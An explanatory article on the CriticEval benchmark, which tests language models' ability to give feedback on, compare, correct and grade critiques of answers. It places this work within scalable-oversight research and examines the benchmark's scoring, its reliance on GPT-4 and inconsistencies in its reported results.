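# CriticEval: measuring how well language models critique answers, as a basis for oversight

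## What CriticEval measures, and why oversight needs it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people to judge their answers. These judgements guide training, and once a model is in use, someone still has to catch its mistakes. Both jobs get harder as the answers get longer and require more expertise. A reviewer cannot check ten thousand lines of code in an afternoon, or check a diagnosis without medical training. A second model might help by writing a critique that points to a specific flaw, such as a loop that stops one step early or a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. Someone who would never have found the flaw may still be able to check whether the critique is right.

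How much this helps depends on the critic, the model or person that produces the critique. CriticEval (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with scoring rules, that measures how well a language model critiques answers. Its items come from nine tasks, including translation, summarising, open-ended chat, mathematics and programming. It tests four abilities: finding the flaws in an answer, comparing two answers, correcting an answer, and grading someone else's critique.

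### Critics in scalable oversight

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for both the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided and the methods that address it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two earlier definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to make a small amount of human oversight sufficient for training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

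Those are different shortages, one of time and one of skill. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds both in the supervision of AI agents, which can act faster than a person can review and can work in fields the reviewer does not know. A critique could ease either shortage, but a bad critique does more harm when the reviewer lacks skill, because a layperson may not notice that a complaint is nonsense, while a hurried expert probably will.

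In scalable oversight, critics point out possible flaws to a human supervisor, or to a weaker model standing in for one, who then decides. A model can also improve itself by criticising its own answer and rewriting it, either before anyone sees the answer or to make better examples for further training. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique, which it credits to Saunders and colleagues (2022), among the ways a weaker system might reliably supervise a stronger one. It also lists debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The verdicts used in training matter because a model learns from them whether they are right or wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) frames the whole oversight problem as supplying accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

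Self-critique in particular is open to doubt. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* that a model able to improve itself needs less human involvement, which is both attractive and dangerous. They add that a model that could detect the flaws in its answer would presumably have avoided them.

Later results suggest that answering and judging are partly separate skills. In *CriticBench*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) found that models better at one were generally better at the other, but weaker models sometimes judged a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model judged its own. If this held on hard problems, it would greatly help supervisors, who may have more reason to trust the weaker model. But the study used questions with known answers, and scalable oversight is mostly concerned with questions without them.

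Such oversight protocols remain closer to research than to practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, nobody had documented a frontier AI laboratory using them in production.

### The four abilities

CriticEval uses the word "critique" more broadly than ordinary English does. A critique can be written feedback, a number, a choice between two answers, or a rewrite of the answer. The sample items that Lan and colleagues printed with the benchmark illustrate the differences.

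**Feedback** is a critique of one answer. It consists of a text that names flaws and suggests repairs, and a score for the answer's quality. One sample question is "How do I make escargot?" A small open model, InternLM-7B, replied that the snails should go into a container under a damp cloth, or into a plastic bag, and spend the night in the refrigerator. The feedback on file objects that escargot is a cooked dish and that the answer ought to cover cleaning the snails, the other ingredients and the cooking itself. The score is 2, on a scale from 1 to 7. (The feedback is slightly muddled. In one sentence the user was not asking how to cook snails, and in the next the answer should have explained the cooking.)

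A supervisor who has never cooked a snail can confirm the critique's main complaint by rereading two sentences. This is a small example of the effect that oversight researchers hope for. The score serves a separate purpose. A supervisor with ten thousand answers and time to read only fifty can use it to sort them, which is hard to do with written comments alone.

**Correction** is a revised version of the flawed answer, which early descriptions of the benchmark call refinement. In the corrected escargot recipe, the cook soaks the snails in salted water for a couple of hours, rinses them, fills the dish with garlic and parsley butter, and bakes it for about 15 minutes at 175°C. Correcting bad answers is useful in itself. It also gives a supervisor some evidence about the critique, because a critique that doesn't lead to a better answer may have been weak. The evidence is stronger for programs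 and mathematics problems, because the corrected version either passes or fails.

**Comparison** is a critique of two answers. It also has a text and a verdict, which here is the choice of the better answer. In one example, a user asks whether anyone has announced a release date for the new Elder Scrolls video game. Answer A gives the release date of *The Elder Scrolls Online: Tamriel Unlimited*, March 10, 2015. Answer B states that it has no access to such information and suggests the game's official website. The verdict in the reference critique is B, because A gives a date for the wrong game.

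Choices like this are standard training data. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions to train other models. A critic that chose well could make some of these comparisons in people's place. But a preference doesn't show whether the preferred answer is any good. B is the better answer in this pair but still contains no date, so a supervisor who saw only the verdict would learn less than one who also read the explanation.

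**Meta-feedback** is a score given to a critique. It matters because if a model does the first check of an answer, its critique needs checking too. In the sample item, a user asks how to detail a car, which means to clean it thoroughly inside and out. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, misunderstood the request and gave instructions that include removing the fuel tank, seat belts and parts of the dashboard, disassembling the engine, cleaning everything and putting the car back together. The feedback under evaluation describes these instructions as relevant and comprehensive, and suggests washing the car first and using microfibre towels. Three people graded that feedback 6, 5 and 4, and the benchmark records the average, 5.

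Those grades are generous for feedback that missed the central mistake. A critic that noticed this and graded the feedback 1 would be further from the human scores than a critic that also missed the mistake. One item doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that closer agreement with people can mean a less accurate judgment of the feedback.

Lan and colleagues collected scores but no written explanations for meta-feedback. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model's grades for critiques follow human grades, but not whether the model can explain what is wrong with a critique. A supervisor would want that explanation when deciding whether to believe the critic.

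### What earlier tests left out

By early 2024, many datasets tested models as judges. Lan and colleagues compared CriticEval with 19 others and found that only CriticEval covered all four abilities. Seventeen of the others covered just one. The test data for Auto-J, a model with extra training on critiques, and the CriticBench of Lin and colleagues each covered two.

Fifteen of the 19 contained only scores or preferences, so they offered no way to grade what a critic wrote. The other four included written critiques but were small, with 232 to 450 texts each, compared with 3,608 in CriticEval. Researchers who graded written critiques often used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, without giving it a reference critique. GPT-4 had to work out for itself what a good critique would contain, and if it missed the same flaw as the critic, it gave the critic a high mark. Lan and colleagues call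 this use of GPT-4 unreliable in their conference slides. They instead gave GPT-4 a reference critique that people had checked and revised for each text it graded.

Both of the older benchmarks named CriticBench also sort answers only into right and wrong, while CriticEval has low-, medium- and high-quality answers as well as correct ones. The high-quality group is probably the most interesting for oversight, because a mostly sound answer with one small error is the kind a tired reviewer would approve.

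The comparison is slightly too favorable to CriticEval. Several of the 19 datasets, such as SummEval for summaries and WMT-22 for translations, exist mainly to check automatic scoring methods against human scores, and nobody designed them as broad tests of critics. The claim about size is also wrong. The paper's text says that only Chat Arena and SummEval have more scored items than CriticEval, but its own table lists 2,892 for CriticEval, 33,750 for WMT-22, 4,500 for Just-Eval, more than 3,000 for each of the other two CriticBenches, and just 1,600 for SummEval. (The counts by task elsewhere in the paper add up to 5,972 items, where the comparison table implies 6,500.) CriticEval's real advantage is that it includes written critiques and covers several abilities in one benchmark. There is outside support for at least its breadth. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a later dataset of expert-marked solutions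 for oversight research, describes SummEval, WMT-22, MetaCritique and the CriticBench of Lin and colleagues as narrower in tasks or domains.

### Three benchmarks, one name

Lan and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 21 February 2024 and called the benchmark CriticBench. Luo and colleagues had already used that name in October 2023, and Lin and colleagues also chose it in February 2024. Lan and colleagues posted two more versions within two days and another two in September and October. They renamed the benchmark CriticEval before the paper was published at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Tian Lan and Wenwei Zhang head its list of seven authors.

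The shared name is more than a small nuisance because the three tests measure different things, as an example from Luo and colleagues illustrates. A buyer with a $2 coupon gets two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with the second pack free, and the task is to find the cost per razor. PaLM-2-L, a Google model, left out the free pack and answered 75 cents. When used to critique its own answer, the same model identified the omission, calculated 25 cents and returned the verdict "incorrect". The benchmark compares only that final verdict with the known label. A critique that wrongly blamed the coupon but also ended with "incorrect" would have received the same score, even though it would have directed a supervisor to the wrong step.

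The benchmark of Lin and colleagues also scores the verdict alone, though it adds a second stage in which the model corrects the answer. It scores verdicts by F1, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of answers the critic called wrong that were wrong, and R is the share of wrong answers it caught. Random guessing scores 50.80 out of 100. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 86.04, but the average over 15 models was 50.65, so on average the models were no better than random guessing at telling whether an answer was wrong.

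The wording of the prompt made a large difference as well. Vicuna-13B, an open model, flagged 22% of the answers as wrong when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and under 5% when it also asked for an analysis. About 52% of the answers were actually wrong. Anyone comparing critic scores across papers should check the prompts before drawing conclusions about the models.

| | Luo and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
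|---|---|---|---|
| Name | CriticBench | CriticBench | CriticBench, later CriticEval |
| First appeared | October 2023 | February 2024 | February 2024 |
| Institutions | Google Research, UC San Diego | Tsinghua University, University of Hong Kong | Beijing Institute of Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Material | Mathematics, code, question answering | Five kinds of reasoning, from 15 datasets | Nine tasks, including translation, chat and harmlessness |
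| What the critic does | Judges one answer right or wrong | Judges one answer right or wrong, then corrects it | Feedback, comparison, correction, meta-feedback |
| Grades for written critiques | No | No | Yes, except in meta-feedback |
| Items | About 3,000 | About 3,800 | About 6,000 |

When a paper cites "CriticBench" without naming authors, you can usually tell which benchmark it means from the results it reports. An F1 score indicates the one by Lin and colleagues, and plain accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts indicates the one by Luo and colleagues. Grades from 1 to 10 for written critiques, or any mention of meta-feedback, indicate the early version of CriticEval. Dates are less reliable. For example, *FindTheFlaws* cites CriticEval as a 2025 paper.

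## Building the test and scoring a critic

A test of critics needs answers with known flaws. Lan and colleagues gathered questions, had a range of models answer them, had GPT-4 draft critiques of the answers, and paid people to revise the drafts. GPT-4 took part in nearly every step, which matters because it also grades the critics.

### Questions and answers

Each of the nine tasks has about 100 questions, all from public datasets. A computer can check the answers in four of the tasks, two in mathematics and two in coding. In one mathematics task, the model reasons in words, and in the other it writes a short program to calculate the answer. In one of the coding tasks, the critic is given the result of running the code. The other five tasks, which have no mechanical check, are translation, summarising, question answering, general chat, and harmlessness, where the critic looks for harmful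 content in a reply.

For mathematics and code, the researchers kept only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got wrong, because easy questions would have produced too few flawed answers. This was sensible at the time, but it tied the difficulty to the open models of 2023. One source, GSM8K, is a set of grade-school word problems. A current model can find the flaw in an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the two answers, so success here doesn't show that it could criticise work it couldn't do itself.

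The researchers took all the questions from the test portions of public datasets so that models wouldn't have seen them in training. This works only if developers kept those test sets out of their training data.

Ten models, from InternLM-7B to GPT-4, wrote the answers. GPT-4 proposed a score from 1 to 7 for each one, and people checked and adjusted the scores. The researchers then picked a low-, a medium- and a high-quality answer to each question. Answers labelled high quality can still contain errors. One such answer, which scored 5, responded to a request for cool music from the 1920s with "King of the Jazz Band", which isn't a recognisable song, and "In the Mood", which Glenn Miller recorded in 1939.

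The benchmark also needs answers without flaws, to catch critics that invent them. For mathematics and code, GPT-4 wrote these answers after being given the true solution. For the other tasks, GPT-4 revised its own answer over several rounds, and the researchers kept the last version. A "correct" chat answer is therefore GPT-4's best attempt, and a critic that finds a real flaw in one may lose marks for it. The coding task that shows the result of running the code includes no correct answers, because the result would reveal that they are correct.

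### Writing the reference critiques

GPT-4-turbo drafted feedback on each answer and then a correction. It also compared answers in easy pairs, which had one low-quality and one high-quality answer, and hard pairs, which had one medium-quality and one high-quality answer. For mathematics and code, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo the correct answers because it struggled to criticise that work without them.

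People recruited through a crowdsourcing platform then revised the drafts. They looked up factual claims online, deleted any mention of the true answers, and threw out questions whose official solutions were wrong. The researchers inspected 5% of the results and sent work back when they found too many errors.

The annotators revised 25.22% of the feedback, 34.83% of the comparisons and 48.37% of the corrections, so roughly three quarters of the reference feedback appears to be GPT-4's own text. Lan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's feedback needed the least revision. That may be true, but a missing point in a critique is also harder to notice than a mistake in a rewritten answer. The annotators agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.79, but they had all read the same draft, which probably made their judgements more similar.

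Adding a new task costs $306.62, of which $3.09 is for GPT-4's drafts and $303.53 is for human work. At the hourly wage of $5.69, the human share pays for about 53 hours of work on 400 items, or eight minutes per item, split among three annotators and a supervisor. That is plenty for the escargot answer but seems short for a program with a subtle bug.

At $306.62 per task, CriticEval's nine tasks cost about $2,760. Critiques for Shepherd, an earlier critique model, cost $8 each. At that price, having people write all of CriticEval's critiques from scratch would have cost $28,864.

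For the meta-feedback items, by contrast, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two critique-tuned models (models trained further on examples of critiques) wrote the feedback, and the human graders had no GPT-4 draft to start from.

### Turning critiques into scores

Lan and colleagues report two kinds of score, with slightly misleading names. An "objective" score comes from a formula rather than a judge model, though most of these formulas compare the critic with human judgements. A "subjective" score is GPT-4-turbo's grade for a text.

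The critic rates each answer from 1 to 7, and the benchmark computes the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, which measures how well the two rankings of the answers agree. The result runs from -1 to 1, and the paper multiplies it by 100. Only the order counts, so if people rate three answers 2, 4 and 6 and the critic rates them 5, 6 and 7, the critic gets a perfect 100. That critic would be fine for sorting answers, but a supervisor who used it to reject everything rated below 4 would accept all three, including the one people rated 2.

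Meta-feedback uses the same formula, with ratings of feedback in place of ratings of answers. The critic also sees the reference critique, which makes the task easier than judging a critique without a reference.

(Anyone repeating the test should settle one detail first. The paper describes critics that reason in writing before they give a number, but its sample prompt asks for the number directly.)

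**Choices between two answers.** Models often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. The benchmark therefore presents every pair in both orders and gives credit only if the critic picks the better answer both times:

score = (pairs judged correctly in both orders) / (all pairs)

A critic that always picks the first answer scores 0. The sample prompt has three options, A, B and "none of the translations are significantly better", so a critic that chooses at random scores 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. The third option never earns credit, even on a hard pair where it might be a fair answer.

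This rule makes the scores look low beside those of benchmarks that show each pair once. GPT-4-turbo scored 57.33%. If each pair had been shown in only one order, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 57% to 79%, depending on whether it got the failed pairs wrong in both orders or only one.

CriticEval scores corrections in mathematics and code by pass rate, the share of corrected answers that match the known result or pass the test cases. For the other five tasks, the judge model grades the correction. In both cases, the model being tested receives the reference feedback along with the flawed answer, so the main correction score measures how well it acts on a good critique. A model could score well without being able to find the flaw. The code scores are also coarse. Nearly all are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 items per coding task, although the paper's item counts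 list 50. With 30 items, one more passing program would raise a task's score by over three points.

To grade a written critique, the judge model is given the question, the answer or answers, the critique and the reference critique. Its instructions fix the reference at 8 out of 10 and allow a higher grade for a better critique. The judge explains its view before it gives a grade. Qwen-72B-Chat, an open model, asked for more songs and more background in the answer about 1920s music but didn't notice that the titles were wrong, and its critique got a 2.

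These grades can expose problems that checking only the verdict would miss. In one comparison, InternLM-7B-Chat chose the better of two Chinese translations, but praised it for rendering "clarinet" correctly when the translation used the word for "flute". Its written critique got only a 4.

| What the critic produces | Score | Random guessing gets | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of an answer | Spearman correlation × 100 | 0 | 63.54 |
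| Rating of feedback | Spearman correlation × 100 | 0 | 62.90 |
| Choice between two answers | % right in both orders | about 11 | 57.33 |
| Correction, mathematics and code | % that pass | close to 0 | 69.67 |
| Written feedback | Judge's grade, 1 to 10 | – | 7.84 |
| Written comparison | Judge's grade, 1 to 10 | – | 7.89 |
| Correction, other tasks | Judge's grade, 1 to 10 | – | 7.69 |

### What goes into the overall score

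The overall subjective score is the average of the three grades, 7.81 for GPT-4-turbo. The overall objective score takes more work, because correlations can be negative and percentages can't. The benchmark first moves each correlation onto a scale from 0 to 100 by adding 100 and halving the result. For GPT-4-turbo, 63.54 becomes 81.77 and 62.90 becomes 81.45. The average is then

(81.77 + 81.45 + 69.67 + 57.33) / 4 ≈ 72.55

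Because of the rescaling, a critic gets points even if its ratings are unrelated to the human ones. Its correlation of 0 becomes 50, and two such correlations add 25 points to the overall score. If the critic also guesses at random in the comparisons and corrects nothing, its overall score is nearly 28.

Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model, scored a weak 34.87 overall, since a model with zero correlations would get 25 points from them alone. Its correlations were -8.09 for answers and 11.73 for feedback, and neither differs reliably from zero. It got 5.33% of the comparisons right, less than random guessing would. Most of its points above 25 came from correcting 32.33% of the mathematics and code answers when given the reference feedback. A supervisor looking for a model to find flaws would learn more from the separate scores than from the total.

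### Does the judge model agree with people?

GPT-4-turbo grades the written critiques, so the grades are only as reliable as its judgement. Lan and colleagues tested that judgement on the meta-feedback items in the development set, which is separate from the main test set. The correlation between its grades and human grades was 66.18 when it had the reference critiques and 47.26 when it didn't. The average for people was 79.03. Three other models also did worse without the references, although GPT-3.5-turbo, which did poorly even with them, lost less than a point.

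For comparisons and corrections, three people used the judge's instructions to grade 450 critiques by five models. The judge's correlation with their grades was 82.10 for corrections (people reached 87.04) and 70.27 for comparisons (people reached 76.55).

The references clearly help, at least for feedback, where the researchers also ran the judge without them. An average over hundreds of critiques can be fairly accurate even when many single grades are off, so the grade for one critique is less reliable than a model's average.

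Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, and correlation can't reveal one, because grading every critique two points too high would leave a judge's correlation unchanged.

One case shows both the value of the references and their drawback. A user asked for a recipe for Koldskål, a sweet Danish dish made with buttermilk, eggs, sugar, vanilla and lemon. The answer was a long, repetitive list of chopped vegetables and other ingredients. The critique being scored was one sentence: "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without the reference and a 2 with it.

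Lan and colleagues treat the 2 as the right grade, and the one-sentence critique doesn't help anyone fix the answer. But it is true, and it is enough to reject the answer. The reference critique makes four numbered complaints, two about the wrong dish and two about the repetition. When the judge compares critiques with a reference like this, it gives higher scores to thorough ones, while a busy supervisor might prefer the single sentence.

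### GPT-4 as author, judge and contestant

GPT-4 drafts the references, grades other critiques against them, and appears in the results as one of the critics. If it tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, the draft will lack that flaw, and an annotator with a few minutes may not add it. A GPT-4 critique that misses the flaw will then look much like the reference and score about an 8. A rival critique that finds the flaw will get credit only if GPT-4, as the judge, recognises what it missed when drafting the reference.

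The objective scores also depend partly on GPT-4. The human ratings of answers began as GPT-4's ratings, and the preferred answers in the comparisons began as its choices. Only the pass rates and the human grades for feedback are independent of it.

Lan and colleagues defend the design on grounds of cost and quality. In a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch overlooked obvious and serious problems, and other models wrote much worse drafts than GPT-4. They also note that critiques people wrote unaided got lower grades than GPT-4-turbo's, but GPT-4 was the judge there too. They cite the judge's agreement with people and a plot showing almost no relationship between each model's average grade and the length of its critiques. They concede that the drafts inevitably influenced annotators in open-ended tasks such as chat.

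This is a good case for having GPT-4 write the drafts, but a weaker one for trusting the grades it gives its own critiques. None of the five models behind the 450 critiques was GPT-4, so that check can't show whether the judge favours its own writing. The length plot has one point per model, so it could miss a preference for the longer of two critiques by the same model.

The results give mixed evidence on whether the judge favours GPT-4. It graded the corrections of Qwen-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, at 8.21 and GPT-4-turbo's at 7.69, so any favouritism isn't strong enough to put GPT-4 first everywhere. GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed with people more than GPT-4-turbo did when rating answers (69.35 against 63.54), yet its written feedback got a lower grade (7.49 against 7.84). Bias could explain the lower grade, but so could a real difference between skill at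 rating answers and skill at writing feedback. Regrading the same critiques with a judge from another company would help to separate the two explanations.

### The same design for images

A later benchmark, *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), tried such a swap when it adapted the design for models that handle images as well as text. It has 4,471 answers from more than 500 tasks, such as recognising a logo or finding the bug in a screenshot of code. It keeps the reference critique and its fixed grade of 8. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the references using the known answers and a checklist for each type of task, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, is the judge. Human knowledge enters through the known answers and the checklists, but the procedure has no step for people to revise each critique.

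Scores from the two benchmarks aren't interchangeable. In Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, the critic chooses A or B, so random guessing scores 50% rather than 11%. In their correction prompt, they tell the model that the answer isn't good enough but give no feedback, so the model has to find the flaw itself.

They did find that models that wrote longer critiques generally scored higher. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters beat the 72-billion version, 8.22 to 6.91, which they link to its longer critiques. CriticEval may have avoided this effect because its references are shorter and revised by humans, but the two benchmarks also differ in their judges and material, so the cause is uncertain.

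For the swap, Zeng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write references for a subset of the items, and had GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each grade five models against them. The two judges' rankings differed only in the order of OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Claude judge placed the Claude model lower. This is some evidence against favouritism in the rankings, though five models is a small sample. The grades differed much more. Against the same references, GPT-4o averaged 8.04 with GPT-4.1 as judge, just above the reference level, and 6.72 with Claude.

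## What the scores showed about models, tasks and answers

Lan and colleagues tested 35 models, mostly from 2023 and early 2024. The models included chatbots, critique-tuned models and a few reward models, which rate an answer with a single number and produce no text. All of these models are now out of date, so their rankings are only of historical interest, but the patterns across tasks and answers may have lasted better.

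| | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | InternLM2-20B | Qwen-72B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written feedback (1–10) | 7.84 | 5.21 | 6.03 | 5.57 | 4.12 |
| Written comparison (1–10) | 7.89 | 4.92 | 5.10 | 5.02 | 3.95 |
| Written correction (1–10) | 7.69 | 7.55 | 7.48 | 7.45 | 7.11 |
| Rating answers (correlation × 100) | 63.54 | 51.44 | 58.61 | 42.64 | 32.79 |
| Rating feedback (correlation × 100) | 62.90 | 28.71 | 3.95 | 27.86 | 28.32 |
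| Choosing the better answer (%) | 57.33 | 40.67 | 44.67 | 44.00 | 21.11 |
| Corrections that pass (%) | 69.67 | 64.00 | 50.50 | 54.67 | 42.34 |

### Which models came out ahead

GPT-4-turbo leads the 13 models in the paper's main table in everything except written correction, where Anthropic's Claude-instant is 0.03 ahead. But in the appendix's full tables, both GLM-4 and Baidu's ErnieBot Pro agreed with people more closely than GPT-4-turbo did when rating answers (ErnieBot Pro scored 64.59 against GPT-4-turbo's 63.54). GLM-4 also chose the better answer slightly more often than GPT-4-turbo, though its lead of 0.67 points is only about three pairs out of 450. In written correction, GLM-4 scored 8.10, close behind Qwen-Max and clearly ahead of GPT-4-turbo.

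GPT-4-turbo beat GLM-4, the next-best model, by more than a point in written comparison but by only 0.35 points in written feedback, and GPT-4 judged both. GPT-4-turbo's lead in rating feedback is more convincing because its ratings were compared with human grades. ErnieBot Pro came second on that task, with 54.60.

Lan and colleagues also conclude that open models were approaching the best closed ones. Their example is InternLM2-20B, whose written work averaged 6.20 against 5.89 for GPT-3.5-turbo. That's a fair comparison with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4-turbo averaged 7.81. InternLM2-20B was also nearly useless at rating feedback, with a correlation close to zero. (InternLM2 comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory too, and Wenwei Zhang and Dahua Lin worked on both the model and the benchmark.)

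Translation, one of the nine tasks, affects the rankings for reasons that have little to do with critique. The translation items printed in the paper all go from English into Chinese, which favours models with good Chinese. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, got 5.18 for correcting translations and averaged 7.33 over the five tasks with written corrections, below Qwen-72B's 7.45. Without translation, Mixtral's average rises to 7.87, ahead of Qwen-72B (7.53) and GPT-4-turbo (7.66). A supervisor who works only in English should look at the scores for each task rather than only the average.

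### Size and extra training

Within a model family, bigger models were usually better critics. For written feedback, the Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 3.44, 3.70 and 4.12, and the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion scored 4.05, 4.81 and 5.57. The family mattered at least as much as the size, since InternLM2-7B scored 5.20, more than a point above the Llama2 model with ten times as many parameters.

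Lan and colleagues' claim that scores rise steadily with size in every model family is too strong. Baichuan2-13B scored 3.23 for written feedback, lower than the 7-billion version's 3.74. On the development set, Llama2-70B scored 2.70, lower than Llama2-13B's 3.77, and its ratings of feedback had a correlation of -30.58 with human ratings. Poor judgement would normally give a correlation near zero, so I would suspect a technical fault, such as replies in the wrong format, before concluding that the larger model was a worse critic.

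The benefit of critique-tuning is also smaller than the paper suggests. Lan and colleagues say that critique-tuned 13-billion-parameter models significantly outperform Llama2-70B. For written feedback, Auto-J-13B scored 4.21 against Llama2-70B's 4.12, hardly a difference on a ten-point scale. UltraCM-13B matched Llama2-70B's 4.12 but was worse at rating answers. TigerScore-13B scored 3.31, less than the ordinary Llama2-13B.

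Auto-J chose the better answer in 49.33% of comparisons, more than twice as often as Llama2-13B (22.67%) and more often than GPT-3.5-turbo. So its training may have made its choices more consistent without much improving its explanations of flaws.

Reward models also scored well on comparisons, but their scores may overstate their ability. UltraRM-13B got 54.67%, close to GPT-4-turbo. A reward model usually rates each answer separately, so swapping the order of the pair can't change its choice. If Lan and colleagues ran the reward models that way, random guessing would get 50%, compared with about 11% for a chatbot. UltraRM would then be only slightly better than chance, and another reward model, Ziya-7B, would be worse than chance, at 40.00%.

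### Mathematics and code

Models wrote much worse feedback on mathematics and code than on the other five tasks, with an average grade of 3.19 against 4.92. Written comparisons showed a similar gap. The models chose the better answer in only 11.36% of the mathematics and code pairs, about as often as random guessing would.

Feedback scored lower on mathematics and code than on other tasks, mostly because of the weaker models. GPT-4-turbo's feedback averaged 7.53 on mathematics and code and 8.09 elsewhere, while Llama2-70B's averaged 2.24 and 5.63. These scores fit the explanation that a model which can't solve a problem usually can't find the mistake in someone else's solution. If so, the gap should shrink as models get better at mathematics and programming, and the gap measured here is weak evidence about current models.

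The pattern reverses for meta-feedback, where the average correlation with human grades was 23.06 in mathematics and code and only 3.12 in the other tasks. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that models can evaluate critiques more reliably in technical subjects. The reference critique probably helps, because it identifies the mistake in a calculation and the model can then check whether the feedback mentions it. In chat, two critics can make different and equally reasonable complaints, so the reference is less useful. A supervisor who has no reference critique may not get the same advantage.

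Correction scores also varied by task. Among the five tasks with written corrections, translation was hardest (5.31 on average) and harmlessness was easiest (7.51). Llama2-13B, one of the weaker critics, scored 8.75 for rewriting harmful replies, the same as Qwen-Max and well above GPT-4-turbo's 7.40. Developers train chatbots heavily to avoid harmful replies, so a model can do well on this task by writing its usual safe answer.

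### Good answers and correct answers

Better answers were slightly harder to critique. Average grades for written feedback were 5.14 on low-quality answers, 4.76 on medium ones and 4.66 on high-quality ones. To explain this, annotators sorted the errors in the answers into three types:

| Type of error | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a misused word | 74.68% | 29.48% | 20.42% |
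| Complex, such as faulty reasoning | 16.46% | 45.51% | 31.69% |
| Subtle, such as a slight misreading of the context | 8.86% | 25.00% | 47.89% |

The explanation is plausible but a little circular, because Lan and colleagues define subtle errors as those that are hard to critique. They define complex errors as those that are hard to correct. Medium-quality answers have the most of these errors and were the hardest to correct, with a pass rate of 40.58%, compared with 46.04% for low-quality and 45.19% for high-quality answers.

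The effect is larger among the better critics than the averages suggest. Qwen-Max's grade fell from 7.51 on low-quality answers to 6.04 on high-quality ones, but Llama2-70B's rose from 3.85 to 4.39, and rises like this partly cancel the falls in the averages.

The gap in feedback scores between GPT-4-turbo, a very strong critic, and Qwen-7B-Chat, a very weak one, shrank from almost five points on low-quality answers to about one on correct answers. GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 8.39 to 6.07, while Qwen-7B-Chat's rose from 3.59 to 4.96.

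A critic that rarely finds fault would show the same rise as Qwen-7B-Chat. It would get low grades for missing the flaws in bad answers and higher grades for approving correct ones, even if it hadn't checked them. The average grades don't show whether this happened. To find out, you would need to count how often the critic reports a flaw in flawed answers and in correct ones.

GPT-4-turbo seems to have the opposite problem. It sometimes calls correct content wrong, which accounted for 16.37% of the failures annotators classified in its feedback. Some of its complaints may have been fair, since most of the "correct" answers outside mathematics and code are only GPT-4's best attempts. Auto-J's grade fell to 3.10 on correct answers, its lowest for any quality level, while UltraCM's rose to 4.84, its highest. Both models were trained on critiques written by GPT-4, so such training doesn't by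 itself make a critic too harsh or too lenient.

The correlations for models' ratings of correct answers are unreliable, because Spearman correlation compares how answers are ranked and correct answers should differ little in quality. Baichuan2-13B and Yi-6B had the highest correlations on correct answers (57.15 and 56.49), but their correlations over the whole test set were -6.70 and 4.32.

### Is correction really the easiest ability?

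Written corrections averaged 7.12, compared with 4.89 for feedback and 4.58 for comparisons. Lan and colleagues conclude that correction is the easiest ability. But models were given the reference feedback when they corrected an answer, and the correction grades leave out mathematics and code, where the feedback grades were lowest. In another table, correction averaged 6.18 and feedback 4.92 on the same five tasks, a gap of 1.26 points compared with 2.23 in the headline figures.

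Comparing two answers may well be harder than giving feedback on one, since the critic has to understand both, but a difference of 0.31 points is small. The evidence that rating feedback is harder than rating answers looks stronger, with average correlations of 22.97 for feedback and 35.75 for answers. But the human ratings of answers started as GPT-4's suggestions and the ratings of feedback didn't, which could have made the answer ratings easier for a model to match.

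### How the critiques failed

Annotators also classified the failures in the models' critiques. In feedback, the most common were missing some errors and giving poor suggestions or none. Other critiques labeled correct content as wrong, contained mistakes of their own, were needlessly complicated, or went off topic.

The most common flaw in comparisons was failing to compare the two answers properly, for example by describing each one without explaining which was better. Some critics preferred the worse answer. In corrections, the usual problem was that the revision improved the answer but was still not as good as the reference. Models also ignored parts of the feedback or introduced new errors.

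The judge usually gave lower grades to critiques that missed errors, lacked suggestions or made inaccurate statements. This is reassuring, since a supervisor would care more about these failures than about wordiness.

### When the tables disagree

Some of the paper's tables contradict each other. Llama2-70B's pass rate for corrections is 42.34% in the main table and 6.67% in the table with separate results for each task. The two smaller Llama2 models have the same problem:

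| Model | Pass rate in the main table | Pass rate in the task table |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama2-13B | 24.67% | 8.50% |
| Llama2-70B | 42.34% | 6.67% |

The lower figures follow from the task results printed beside them, and Llama2-70B's pass rate on the development set was also low, at 8.33%. The researchers may have run these models twice and updated only some of the tables. With the lower figure, Llama2-70B's overall objective score would be 39.58 instead of 48.50, and the model would no longer be better than Llama2-13B at corrections.

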